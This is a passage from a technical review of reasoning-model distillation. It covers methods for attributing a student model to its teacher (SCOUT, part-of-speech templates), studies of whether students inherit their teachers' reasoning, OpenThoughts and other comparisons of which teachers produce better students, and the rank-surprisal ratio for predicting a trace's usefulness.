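Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the student. Each copy learned from one of five teachers from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and following instructions, so the students did not learn from long reasoning traces.

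The most obvious method is to pick the teacher whose text is most similar to the student's, but it barely worked. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama-3-8B had a word-overlap score of 0.54 with its real teacher, but 0.56 with both Llama-3-70B and Mixtral. Across models, a classifier that used only similarity scores had an average AUC (the chance that it ranks a true match above a false one) of about 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The method probably fails because models that answer the same question use many of the same words, whichever teacher trained them.

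The researchers also tried perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Gemma's perplexity was much higher on summaries by its own student than on those by other students, although one might expect a teacher's perplexity to be lowest on its own student's text. Perplexity depends on everything in a text, including its subject and any mistakes by a weak student, and these can easily outweigh a trace of the teacher's style.

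Part-of-speech templates worked better. A program finds them by replacing each word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and looking for recurring sequences. "The answer follows easily" and "A student writes clearly" have no words in common but share the template determiner–noun–verb–adverb. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common four-word templates and trained a classifier to predict the teacher from the templates in a text. It was right roughly 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. It usually did better than a classifier that used the words themselves, though not on general instructions.

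#### How SCOUT works

A company may train a student further before releasing it, which could hide the original teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, designed a method for this situation, called SCOUT. Published in September 2026, it needs only text from the student and from a list of candidate teachers. It works as follows:

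1. The student and all the candidates answer the same prompts, usually 200 of them.
2. A program takes the first 2,000 characters of each response, replaces the words with their grammatical categories, and counts every sequence of three, four or five categories.
3. SCOUT averages the counts for each candidate to make a profile. It then drops the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates.
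4. It measures the distance between each of the student's responses and each candidate's profile.
5. It adjusts these distances for how close the other candidates are to the same profile.
6. It picks the candidate with the lowest adjusted score, or abstains if the runner-up is too close.

The adjustment in step 5 deals with candidates whose style is close to everyone's. If $\delta_i(S, T)$ is the distance between the response of student $S$ to prompt $i$ and the profile of candidate $T$, the adjusted score over $N$ prompts is

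$$Z(S, T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i(S, T) - \mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}.$$

Here $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates from $T$'s profile on that prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances over all prompts.

Suppose a student's average distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. The other candidates are on average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases, so the student's scores are −0.2 for A and −1.5 for B. B is the better match, even though the student is slightly closer to A, because the student is much closer to B than the other candidates usually are. The scores differ by 1.3, so SCOUT would name B if the required gap between the best two scores were 1, and abstain if it were 2. An abstention means only that the text doesn't clearly favour one candidate, and it doesn't rule any of them out.

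#### What SCOUT found

Jang and colleagues first trained small students from four base models, training each student on about 1,000 responses from gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-8B. They kept only the students whose benchmark scores improved. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 maths students and 15 of 19 conversation students. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT correctly abstained for every student.

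The patterns behind these results are easy to see, and they have little to do with how to solve a problem. Qwen3-8B often starts a step with "let me", and so did its students. gpt-oss-120b tends to leave out subjects and articles, as in "Need third", and its students wrote fragments such as "Compute product".

The next test used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, along with twelve public models that other groups had built by training these two further. Ten of the twelve had further training by reinforcement learning or similar methods, without any more R1 text. SCOUT had to choose one teacher from a set of candidates that included R1, gpt-oss-120b and an early version of QwQ-32B. It chose R1 for all twelve models on two sets of maths prompts and two sets of conversation prompts, and it did not choose R1 for either of the original base models. The older template classifier identified R1 for nine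 of the twelve on maths prompts but only one on conversation prompts.

Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public series of models, with five teachers among them, from the base model through each stage of training. On both sets of maths prompts, the student moved towards its teacher's style after fine-tuning on the teacher's text. It remained closer to that style than the base model at every later stage, including preference training and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore keep R1's style even if its developers describe it mainly as a product of reinforcement learning.

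Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a different teacher's text can quickly replace a student's style. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 students again on 800 responses from a new teacher, testing each student with both of the other teachers, for 36 cases in total. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 cases after 80 responses and in all 36 after 200. This fits the chemistry study, where Qwen3-8B quickly lost its old style. Reinforcement learning may leave style alone because the model trains on its own text, whereas fine-tuning directly trains it to copy another model's.

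SCOUT also often fails to distinguish a student's teacher from that teacher's other students. In another test with ten candidates, it correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all seven R1 students. When the researchers added the other six students to the candidates each time, it identified R1 only once. The adjustment for closeness can't fully explain this, because the unadjusted distances gave the same totals. So in most cases, an R1 student's sentence patterns were closer to another R1 student's than to R1's.

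We can learn little about problem-solving from SCOUT's success because SCOUT uses only the first 2,000 characters of a response, which is perhaps 500 tokens of a trace that may run to 15,000.

### Do students solve problems like their teachers?

Hu, Lu and colleagues found some evidence that students learn reasoning behaviours and not just the words that signal them. They stopped their R1 student from using words such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but" while it worked. They report that its performance dropped but stayed comparable, and that it found other ways to express doubt and change approach. This leaves open whether the student did these things at the same points as R1 would.

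*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the length of students' traces varies between questions. The title contrasts two Chinese sayings, one about a person who copies another's way of walking and forgets their own, and one about a student who surpasses the teacher. Earlier research had found that reasoning models tend to write longer traces for questions that take people longer to answer. If students learn their teacher's way of working, they should show this pattern too, and write their longest traces on the same questions as the teacher.

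The researchers tested R1, its six R1-Distill students and six ordinary instruction-following models from the same Qwen and Llama families. The questions, all of which had human response times, covered arithmetic, logic, relations between objects, and everyday judgements about causes. For each group, they calculated the average correlation between trace length and human response time. They also compared trace lengths with R1's on each question, after removing differences between tasks. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

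| Models | Correlation with human response times | Question-by-question correlation with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | – |
| R1-Distill students | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary instruction-following models | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The students' traces were about as long as R1's overall, but they were not long on the same questions. In this respect, the students matched R1 slightly less well than models that had never trained on its traces, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

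Hu, Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call a linear inflation law. They divided each model's average trace length by its accuracy, and the result was about 2.44 times as high for the students as for the ordinary models. They conclude that a student stretches its old answers by a fixed factor, however hard the question is. But this can't be the full explanation. The correlations use the logarithm of length, and multiplying every length by 2.44 only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the students' correlation with human response times would have stayed at 0.53. It fell to 0.34, which means that the students also changed which questions got longer answers.

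The comparison has other weaknesses. The ordinary models are not always the ones DeepSeek started from. It trained the two smallest students, for example, from the plain Qwen2.5-Math models, but this test used the instruction-following versions. R1 is also far larger than any of its students, so its closer match with people may come partly from its size as well as from reinforcement learning. And most of the questions were easy for R1, which averaged 97% accuracy, so students might follow it more closely on the competition maths that made up much of their training. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a student uses its teacher's method because it writes in a similar style.

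The chemistry study supports the same conclusion. When Aneesh and colleagues asked their student to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases more often (0.66 per 1,000 tokens, up from 0.27), but its accuracy didn't improve.

The trained student also often solved different reactions from its teacher, Kimi K3. Of the 5,000 test reactions, 1,375 were solved by both models, 765 by only the student, and 1,497 by only Kimi K3. If their successes were unrelated, they would have had about 1,230 in common, so the overlap was only a little above chance.

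Part of this difference arises because the dataset often leaves out the chemical that drives a reaction. In those cases, Kimi K3 usually concluded that nothing would happen, while the student had trained on the recorded products and learned to expect a reaction. On reductions, where this omission is common, the student got 43.8% right and Kimi K3 got 2.6%.

The starting model also mattered. Aneesh and colleagues trained a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same Kimi K3 traces. It reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for Qwen3-8B at the same stage and 57.4% for Kimi K3 itself. On the 103 test reactions that build a ring containing an atom other than carbon, the larger student got 42.7% right and the smaller one got none.

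## What did OpenThoughts find when it changed the teacher?

While building its third corpus, the OpenThoughts team compared R1, the teacher in its earlier pipeline experiments, with QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B produced the best students on average, even though R1 itself averaged higher than QwQ-32B on the tests.

The result is good evidence that the teacher affects accuracy. It doesn't explain why, because the experiment compared only the students' scores, not their reasoning.

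### How the comparison worked

Guha and colleagues ran the experiment separately for code, maths and science questions. For each subject, they collected 31,600 examples from each of the three teachers, using the same sampling settings. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset, going through the data five times. This produced nine students, each trained on one teacher's examples in one subject.

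OpenThoughts tested every student on the same eight benchmarks, whatever subject it was trained on. Three test maths (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500), three test programming (CodeElo, CodeForces and part of LiveCodeBench), and two test science (GPQA-Diamond and JEEBench, drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam). The overall average gives each benchmark equal weight, so science counts for less than maths or programming.

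| Training questions | Teacher | All eight | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Code | R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Code | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
| Maths | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Maths | R1 | 41.6 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Maths | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 |
| Science | QwQ-32B | 39.1 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 48.0 |
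| Science | R1 | 35.9 | 7.1 | 55.9 | 49.0 |
| Science | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 21.7 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 36.4 |
| None (base model) | – | 31 | 17 | 46 | 29 |

QwQ-32B had the highest overall average for all three kinds of question, ahead of R1 by 1.9 points for code, 2.6 for maths and 3.2 for science.

### What the averages hide

When trained on maths questions, QwQ-32B's student scored 6.8 points higher than R1's on maths and 6.5 points higher on science, but 4 points lower on code. Both students did worse on code than the base model, which averaged about 17. Training only on maths traces seems to have made the students worse at writing code, or at least at writing it in a form the tests accept.

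When trained on science questions, R1's student scored a point higher than QwQ-32B's on the science benchmarks. QwQ-32B ranked first overall because its student did better on maths and code.

These details matter because a real corpus mixes subjects. Guha and colleagues chose the winner by its average over all eight benchmarks, which assumes that a gain in a subject missing from the training data will remain once data on that subject is added. One of their own experiments casts doubt on this. They added the same science dataset to two code datasets whose students had scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA-Diamond, and the new students both scored 52.7.

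If the same is true of differences between teachers, the most useful comparison is between students tested on the subject they trained on. On that comparison, QwQ-32B leads by 2.3 points on code and 6.8 on maths, and R1 leads by 1 point on science. QwQ-32B would still have been a sensible choice for OpenThoughts3, because 850,000 of the dataset's 1.2 million examples are maths.

### How reliable are the gaps?

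Guha and colleagues give two sets of scores for R1's students on code and maths questions. The ones in the table above are identical to scores from their earlier experiment on filtering answers, so they probably come from the same students. An appendix gives lower scores for R1:

| Training questions | R1 scores | All eight | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Main comparison | 42.3 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
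| Code | Appendix | 38.0 | 19.2 | 54.3 | 41.8 |
| Maths | Main comparison | 41.6 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Maths | Appendix | 40.6 | 13.3 | 62.5 | 48.5 |

QwQ-32B has the higher overall average in both sets of results, but its lead on code questions is 1.9 points in one and 6.2 in the other. Whether R1 leads on science after training on code questions depends on which set is right. In the main comparison, R1's student scores 46.5 and QwQ-32B's scores 44.6, but in the appendix R1's student scores 41.8 and is behind. R1 leads on code after training on maths questions in both sets.

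Filtering may explain part of the discrepancy on code questions. The higher R1 score matches that of the student trained on answers that a text classifier selected, the best filter the team tried. A student trained on randomly selected R1 answers averaged 39.8. The appendix score for code, 19.2, also has a standard error of 3.4, while most of the others are below 1, so one of the test runs may have gone wrong.

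The standard errors come from testing the same student several times. They leave out the variation from training a new student on the same data, so they can't be used to tell how much of a gap is due to chance. A difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be noise. The 6.8-point gap on maths is harder to dismiss, and it grows to 9.1 points with the appendix scores.

### Why the Phi-4 student scored almost zero on code

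Phi-4-reasoning-plus often leaves out the label that identifies a block of text as Python code. The team's testing program uses this label to find code, so it marked many of the model's answers wrong without running them. The teacher itself scored only 0.8–3.5 on the three programming benchmarks.

Phi-4's student probably also learned to leave code unlabelled. It scored 0.5 on code after training on Phi-4's answers to code questions, but 7.1 after training on maths questions, where it would have seen fewer examples of unlabelled code. The 0.5 is therefore very weak evidence about whether the student could program.

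Missing labels don't explain the low scores in other subjects, though. Phi-4 averaged 85.4 on the maths benchmarks, close to R1's 88.1, but the student trained on its maths traces scored 49.0, barely above the base model's 46. The student trained on its science traces scored only 28.8 on maths, well below the base model. The fixed sampling settings may have suited Phi-4 badly, or its traces may have had other formatting problems. Finding out would require a closer look at the traces.

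### Was R1 really the stronger model?

The result surprised developers, who had generally assumed that the better problem-solver would be the better teacher. R1 beat QwQ-32B by about 9 points on both CodeElo and GPQA-Diamond, and by 22 on JEEBench. In a 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ryan Marten of the OpenThoughts team compared a strong model that teaches poorly to a brilliant researcher who is a poor lecturer.

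But R1 wasn't stronger in every subject. The next table compares each teacher's own average with that of the student it trained on the same subject, using the main R1 scores:

| Subject | R1 | Its student | QwQ-32B | Its student | Phi-4 | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 58.8 | 27.2 | 59.9 | 29.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Maths | 88.1 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| Science | 83.0 | 49.0 | 67.5 | 48.0 | 75.2 | 36.4 |

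QwQ-32B scored slightly higher than R1 on code and maths, and its students scored higher than R1's. R1 scored much higher on science, and its science student scored slightly higher too. The better solver was therefore also the better teacher in every subject. However, the size of the gap between the teachers didn't predict the size of the gap between their students. On maths, QwQ-32B led by about 1 point and its student by 6.8, while on science R1 led by more than 15 points and its student by only 1.

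Most of R1's overall advantage comes from JEEBench. On the other seven benchmarks, the two teachers' averages are almost equal, at 73.5 for R1 and 73.2 for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B's JEEBench score may also be too low. It scored 69.9, while OpenThinker3-7B, the final student trained on its traces, scored 72.4. Guha and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on JEEBench because it often used up its token limit before answering, and the same could have happened to QwQ-32B. They treat the 7B model's higher score as a case of a student surpassing its teacher, which is also possible.

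Phi-4 is a clearer example of a good solver that taught badly. It beat QwQ-32B by nearly 8 points on science, yet its science student scored 11.6 points lower than QwQ-32B's.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be another example of a stronger model that is a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues had Claude write new traces for s1K, a set of about 1,000 questions, and compared the resulting student with one trained on R1's traces. Claude scored about 76% on GPQA-Diamond when it had enough tokens, slightly above R1's 73.7%, but its student scored 51.5%, while R1's scored 63.6%. When the team replaced only the code traces in OpenThoughts-114K with Claude's, Claude's student did better on two benchmarks and R1's did better on the other two.

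### What could explain QwQ-32B's advantage?

QwQ-32B may be easier for the student to imitate. Like the student, QwQ-32B uses the Qwen2.5 architecture, according to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026). If the two models trained on similar text, the student may already have assigned a higher probability to QwQ-32B's traces than to R1's, and so had less unfamiliar wording to learn.

The team did train one student from another family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.2 to 83.8, and it also made large gains on several other benchmarks. So a student doesn't have to be a Qwen model to benefit from QwQ-32B's traces. But the experiment didn't include a Llama student trained on R1's traces, so we don't know whether QwQ-32B would still have been the better teacher. Experiments for Klear-Reasoner, another open reasoning model, produced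 the opposite ranking, which is another reason not to assume that QwQ-32B is the better teacher in general.

The pipeline's design probably put QwQ-32B at a disadvantage. Before comparing teachers, the team chose the question sources, the question filters and the number of answers per question, basing each choice on how well students trained on R1's answers performed. Those choices should suit R1 at least as well as any other teacher. QwQ-32B still produced better students, and its lead might have been larger if the team had tuned the pipeline for it.

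Trace length is another possible cause. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, with traces averaging about 11,600 tokens. They trained one student on all of them and another only on those with traces of up to 8,192 tokens. The average score on four benchmarks was 51.4 for the first student and 42.3 for the second. The second student was trained on fewer examples, so length may not account for the whole drop. Still, if QwQ-32B wrote longer traces than R1 on the same questions, that alone might have given its students an advantage.

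More accurate traces are a less likely explanation, at least for maths. When OpenThoughts used a language model to remove R1's wrong answers to maths questions, the student trained on the remaining traces averaged 40.0 overall, compared with 41.6 for a student trained on a random selection of the same size.

QwQ-32B's traces could also have helped because they check results more often, explain each step more fully or try different methods. The experiment can't separate these effects, because changing the teacher changes all these traits at once.

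### Why OpenThoughts2 and OpenThoughts3 are not a matched pair

The project's public models seem to offer an easy way to compare the two teachers. OpenThinker2-7B and OpenThinker3-7B are Qwen2.5 students of the same size. The first was trained on OpenThoughts2-1M, which relies on R1, and the second on OpenThoughts3-1.2M, which uses only QwQ-32B. An interpretability researcher could compare the students' activations and attribute any differences to the teachers.

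That would be a mistake, because the corpora differ in much more than the teacher:

| | OpenThoughts2-1M | OpenThoughts3-1.2M |
|---|---|---|
| Main teacher | R1 | QwQ-32B |
| Question sources | Top performers from a trial of 26, including OpenR1-Math, AutoMathText and CodeFeedback | One for maths, two for code and two for science |
| Check on answers | About 600,000 verified maths samples and 200,000 unverified maths and code samples | None |

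The team also developed OpenThoughts3's question filters and its use of 16 answers per question after OpenThoughts2.

Any of these changes might affect a student as much as the change of teacher did. QwQ-32B led R1 by only 1.9–3.2 points in the main comparison, while choosing maths questions by answer length raised the overall average by 6.7 points over choosing them at random. In an experiment with OpenThoughts-114K, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 45.0 without answer verification and 41.9 with it, but a 32-billion-parameter student did better with verification.

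The two public students behave differently. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.7% for OpenThinker2-7B. It also gave harmful answers to 55.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 42.8%. These scores don't separate the effect of the teacher, QwQ-32B, from that of the rest of the recipe.

The same problem would affect a comparison of their internal mechanisms. If a crosscoder found a backtracking feature that was much stronger in OpenThinker2-7B, the difference might come from R1's habits, the choice of questions, or training on verified answers. The teacher experiment was a matched comparison, so its students would be a much better pair, especially the two trained on maths questions.

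## Do other comparisons rank the teachers in the same way?

Three other studies gave several teachers the same questions and trained students on the answers. Their rankings only partly agree with the OpenThoughts ranking. In one study, R1 was a better teacher than QwQ-32B on two of three tests, and in another, the order of R1-0528 and QwQ-32B depended on the student. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus was again the worst teacher.

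### R1 against QwQ-32B on OpenThoughts questions

The most direct check comes from *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The team took a fixed set of questions from OpenThoughts3-1.2M, collected answers from QwQ-32B, R1 and R1-0528, and trained a student on each teacher's answers.

| Test | QwQ-32B | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
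| AIME 2024 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 |

R1-0528 was the best teacher on all three tests. QwQ-32B's student beat R1's by 3 points on AIME 2025, and R1 led by less than a point over the two AIME tests combined, although Su and colleagues call QwQ-32B the weakest teacher. The clearest reversal is in programming, where R1 led by 6.5 points but QwQ-32B had led by 2.3 in the OpenThoughts experiment.

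The two experiments differ in several ways. The Klear-Reasoner settings below are the project's general ones, because the team doesn't list separate settings for the teacher comparison.

| | OpenThoughts | Klear-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Training examples | 31,600 for each teacher and subject | Not stated |
| Longest traces in training | About 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
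| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.00008 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 4 |

The amount of data was probably very different. When Su and colleagues trained students on 31,600 maths examples for another experiment, the best one scored 40.8 on AIME 2024, far below even the QwQ-32B student here. The QwQ-32B student scored 53.1 on AIME 2025, almost the same as the 53.3 of OpenThinker3-7B, which trained on all 1.2 million QwQ-32B traces. If QwQ-32B's traces are easier to learn from at first, their advantage could disappear once a student has trained on enough of R1's traces, though nobody has tested this directly.

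Trace length could matter too, because a limit of 16,000 tokens affects a teacher with long traces more than one with short traces. Su and colleagues don't report the lengths for their three teachers. The R1-0528 result is also somewhat uncertain, because the student was an early version of the project's own supervised model and may have differed from the other two students in more than its teacher.

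Su and colleagues attribute the ranking to teacher quality, arguing that stronger models write more accurate and coherent answers. Accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason, because it made little difference in another of their experiments. A student trained only on correct answers scored 32.3 on AIME 2025, and one trained on a mixture of correct and wrong answers scored 32.5. Including wrong answers did some harm on easy questions but helped slightly on hard ones.

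### AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and R1

Tian and colleagues' comparison uses the most training data of the three, but it doesn't include QwQ-32B. They trained Qwen2.5-32B students on the answers that AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and R1 gave to the same 1.89 million questions. The table gives each student's score, with its average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | R1 |
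|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3 (15,300) | 79.4 (13,500) | 70.9 (11,900) |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 (18,200) | 62.2 (17,000) | 52.8 (13,500) |
| MATH-500 | 98.4 (3,500) | 93.9 (6,400) | 95.8 (3,600) |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 (23,400) | 59.6 (13,600) | 57.0 (30,700) |

These gaps are big. On AIME 2024, AM-Thinking-v1's student solved an average of about four more of the 30 problems than R1's student, over 64 attempts at each problem.

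Average trace length can't explain the difference between those two teachers, since both averaged just under 3,800 tokens. But AM-Thinking-v1's lengths varied more. Many of its maths traces were under 1,000 tokens and many were over 10,000, while most of R1's were between 1,000 and 8,000. AM-Thinking-v1's student also wrote long answers on AIME and short ones on MATH-500, and Tian and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the traces. On LiveCodeBench, R1's student wrote answers about eight times as long as the average R1 trace, so many of them may have reached the 49,152-token limit before finishing.

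AM-Thinking-v1's student had the lowest loss throughout training. A separate 32-billion-parameter model also had the lowest perplexity on AM-Thinking-v1's traces, at 2.5, compared with 2.9 for R1's and 3.0 for Qwen3's. Tian and colleagues treat both results as signs of quality. But R1's traces had slightly lower perplexity than Qwen3's, and Qwen3's student still beat R1's on three of the four tests. A simpler explanation for the low loss is that AM-Thinking-v1 was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, so its wording was probably already familiar to the student.

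AM-Thinking-v1 comes from the same team, an internal group at the Chinese property company Beike. The training settings followed the team's earlier work, and the test prompt followed AM-Thinking-v1. Such choices could easily favor the team's own model unintentionally. Others can at least use the released traces to repeat the comparison between AM-Thinking-v1 and Qwen3 with different settings.

### Eleven teachers and five students

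A comparison with one student can't show whether the teachers would rank the same with another. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, January 2026) paired 11 teachers with five base models. Each teacher answered the same 5,000 maths problems three times, using its recommended sampling settings. The researchers kept wrong answers in the data and trained a fresh student on each of the three sets of answers.

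The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The teachers are in order of their own scores on these tests.

| Teacher | Own score | Tokens per trace | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,900 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 12,600 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
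| R1-0528 | 91.1 | 12,100 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 2,600 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 13,100 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,100 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.4 | 3,800 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 10,500 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 82.3 | 8,800 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
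| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 3,600 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 11,000 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

Better solvers were not reliably better teachers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored highest itself but was never the best teacher, and gpt-oss-20b taught all five students better than the stronger gpt-oss-120b did. Yang and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of 0.23 between the teachers' scores and their students' scores, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was highest for the student Qwen3-14B, at 0.49, but with only 11 teachers even that could be chance.

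The best teacher also changed with the student. R1-0528 came within 0.3 points of the best teacher for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but was 4 to 6 points behind for the other three students. R1-0528 suited the Llama students well even though they were about as weak as the Qwen2.5-3B ones, which is evidence against the explanation that its traces are too hard for weak students.

However, the choice of teacher depended less on the student than this might suggest. A developer could have used Qwen3-4B-Thinking for all five students and stayed within a point of the best teacher for each, or used QwQ-32B and stayed within 1.2 points. Qwen3-14B scored 76.8 with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 77.4 with its best teacher, although Yang and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a weak teacher that can be ineffective with this strong student.

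The bottom of the ranking was even more stable. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was last for every student, and gpt-oss-120b was second to last. Phi-4-reasoning-plus came last even with its recommended sampling settings, which the OpenThoughts experiment didn't use, so the settings probably weren't the main problem.

Phi-4 and the two gpt-oss models also wrote by far the shortest traces. Every student trained on the same number of problems, so gpt-oss-120b's students trained on only about a fifth as much text as R1-0528's. This difference may have contributed to gpt-oss-120b's poor result. That result conflicts with the matched comparison by Du and colleagues, in which gpt-oss-120b was a better teacher than R1-0528.

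### Measuring whether a trace suits a student

A student has little to learn from a trace if it already assigns a high probability to every word, and it may not learn much if the trace is too unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues call the balance between these extremes informative alignment, and they propose a way to measure it before training.

The measure uses two quantities for each token $t_k$ in the trace. The surprisal is the token's term in the training loss,

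$$s_k = -\log p(t_k \mid c_k),$$

where $p$ is the student's probability and $c_k$ is the text before the token. The rank, $r_k$, is one plus the number of tokens in the vocabulary that the student considers more likely. The two can come apart. If the student is unsure how to open a paragraph, "Wait" might have a probability of only 0.1 and still rank third.

The measure is meant to find tokens like this, which are new to the student but still among its top predictions. Dividing rank by surprisal gives them a low value. Averaging $r_k / s_k$ over the trace doesn't work, however, because a token to which the student assigns a probability near 1 has a surprisal near zero. At a probability of 0.9999999, the ratio is about ten million, so a few such tokens dominate the average.

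Yang and colleagues therefore weight each token's ratio by its surprisal, so that near-certain tokens count for little. The surprisals then cancel:

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k \,(r_k / s_k)}{\sum_k s_k} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

They also count any rank above 100 as 100, since the student can hardly distinguish between tokens that far down the list. The result is the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

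Here are three invented traces of three tokens each, with every token's rank in brackets after its probability:

| Trace | Probabilities and ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too familiar | 0.9 (1), 0.8 (1), 0.7 (1) | 3 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| Suitable | 0.9 (1), 0.3 (2), 0.2 (2) | 5 | 2.92 | 1.7 |
| Too strange | 0.9 (1), 0.01 (12), 0.001 (150) | 113 | 11.62 | 9.7 |

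Surprisal alone would rank the suitable trace somewhere between the familiar one and the strange one, but the ratio gives the suitable trace the lowest value.

Real traces show the same extremes. One from gpt-oss-20b contains the clipped phrase "Check no extra trick", where the student, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked "no" 504th and "trick" 1,414th among possible next words. In a passage from Nemotron-Super, nearly every word was the student's top-ranked prediction.

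The formula is a rule of thumb, and Yang and colleagues say they have found no theory that explains it. They arrived at it partly by simulating a student with one common writing style and one rare one. Text in the rare style had the lowest average ratio, 1.30, compared with 1.69 for the common style and 2.23 for a style the student didn't have at all. On this view, the best teacher brings out something the base model can already do but seldom does.

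### How well does the measure predict results?

For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers by the ratio and compared this ranking with the students' scores after training. They did the same with other measures. The table shows the strength of the correlations, ignoring their sign:

| Measure | Average | Range across students |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
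| Trace length combined with counts of certain words | 0.65 | 0.55–0.75 |
| GRACE, based on the student's gradients | 0.59 | 0.25–0.75 |
| Average rank | 0.59 | 0.41–0.68 |
| Trace length | 0.53 | 0.45–0.68 |
| Quality as judged by a language model | 0.52 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 | 0.24–0.70 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.33 | 0.10–0.54 |
| Teacher's own score | 0.23 | 0.03–0.49 |

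The second-best measure is a crude one that scores traces higher if they are long or use more words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", yet it predicted the results better than a language model's judgement of the reasoning. The words themselves may not be what helps, since teachers that use them often may differ in many other ways.

The ratio clearly did best, but its average correlation of 0.86 may be optimistic. It drops to 0.70 when the ranks are cut off at 50 instead of 100. Part of the correlation also comes from separating Phi-4 and the two gpt-oss models from the other eight teachers. Among those eight, the published figures give an average correlation of about 0.7. The ratio also puts the remaining three in exactly the wrong order for all five students. It rates Phi-4's traces as the most suitable of the three and gpt-oss-20b's as the least, but Phi-4's students did worst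 and gpt-oss-20b's did best.

The ratio is also less specific to each student than its definition suggests, and most of what it captures seems to be common to these students. QwQ-32B's traces had the lowest ratio for every student. When Yang and colleagues used the ratio calculated with Qwen3-14B to predict the results of all five students, the correlation was still 0.79.

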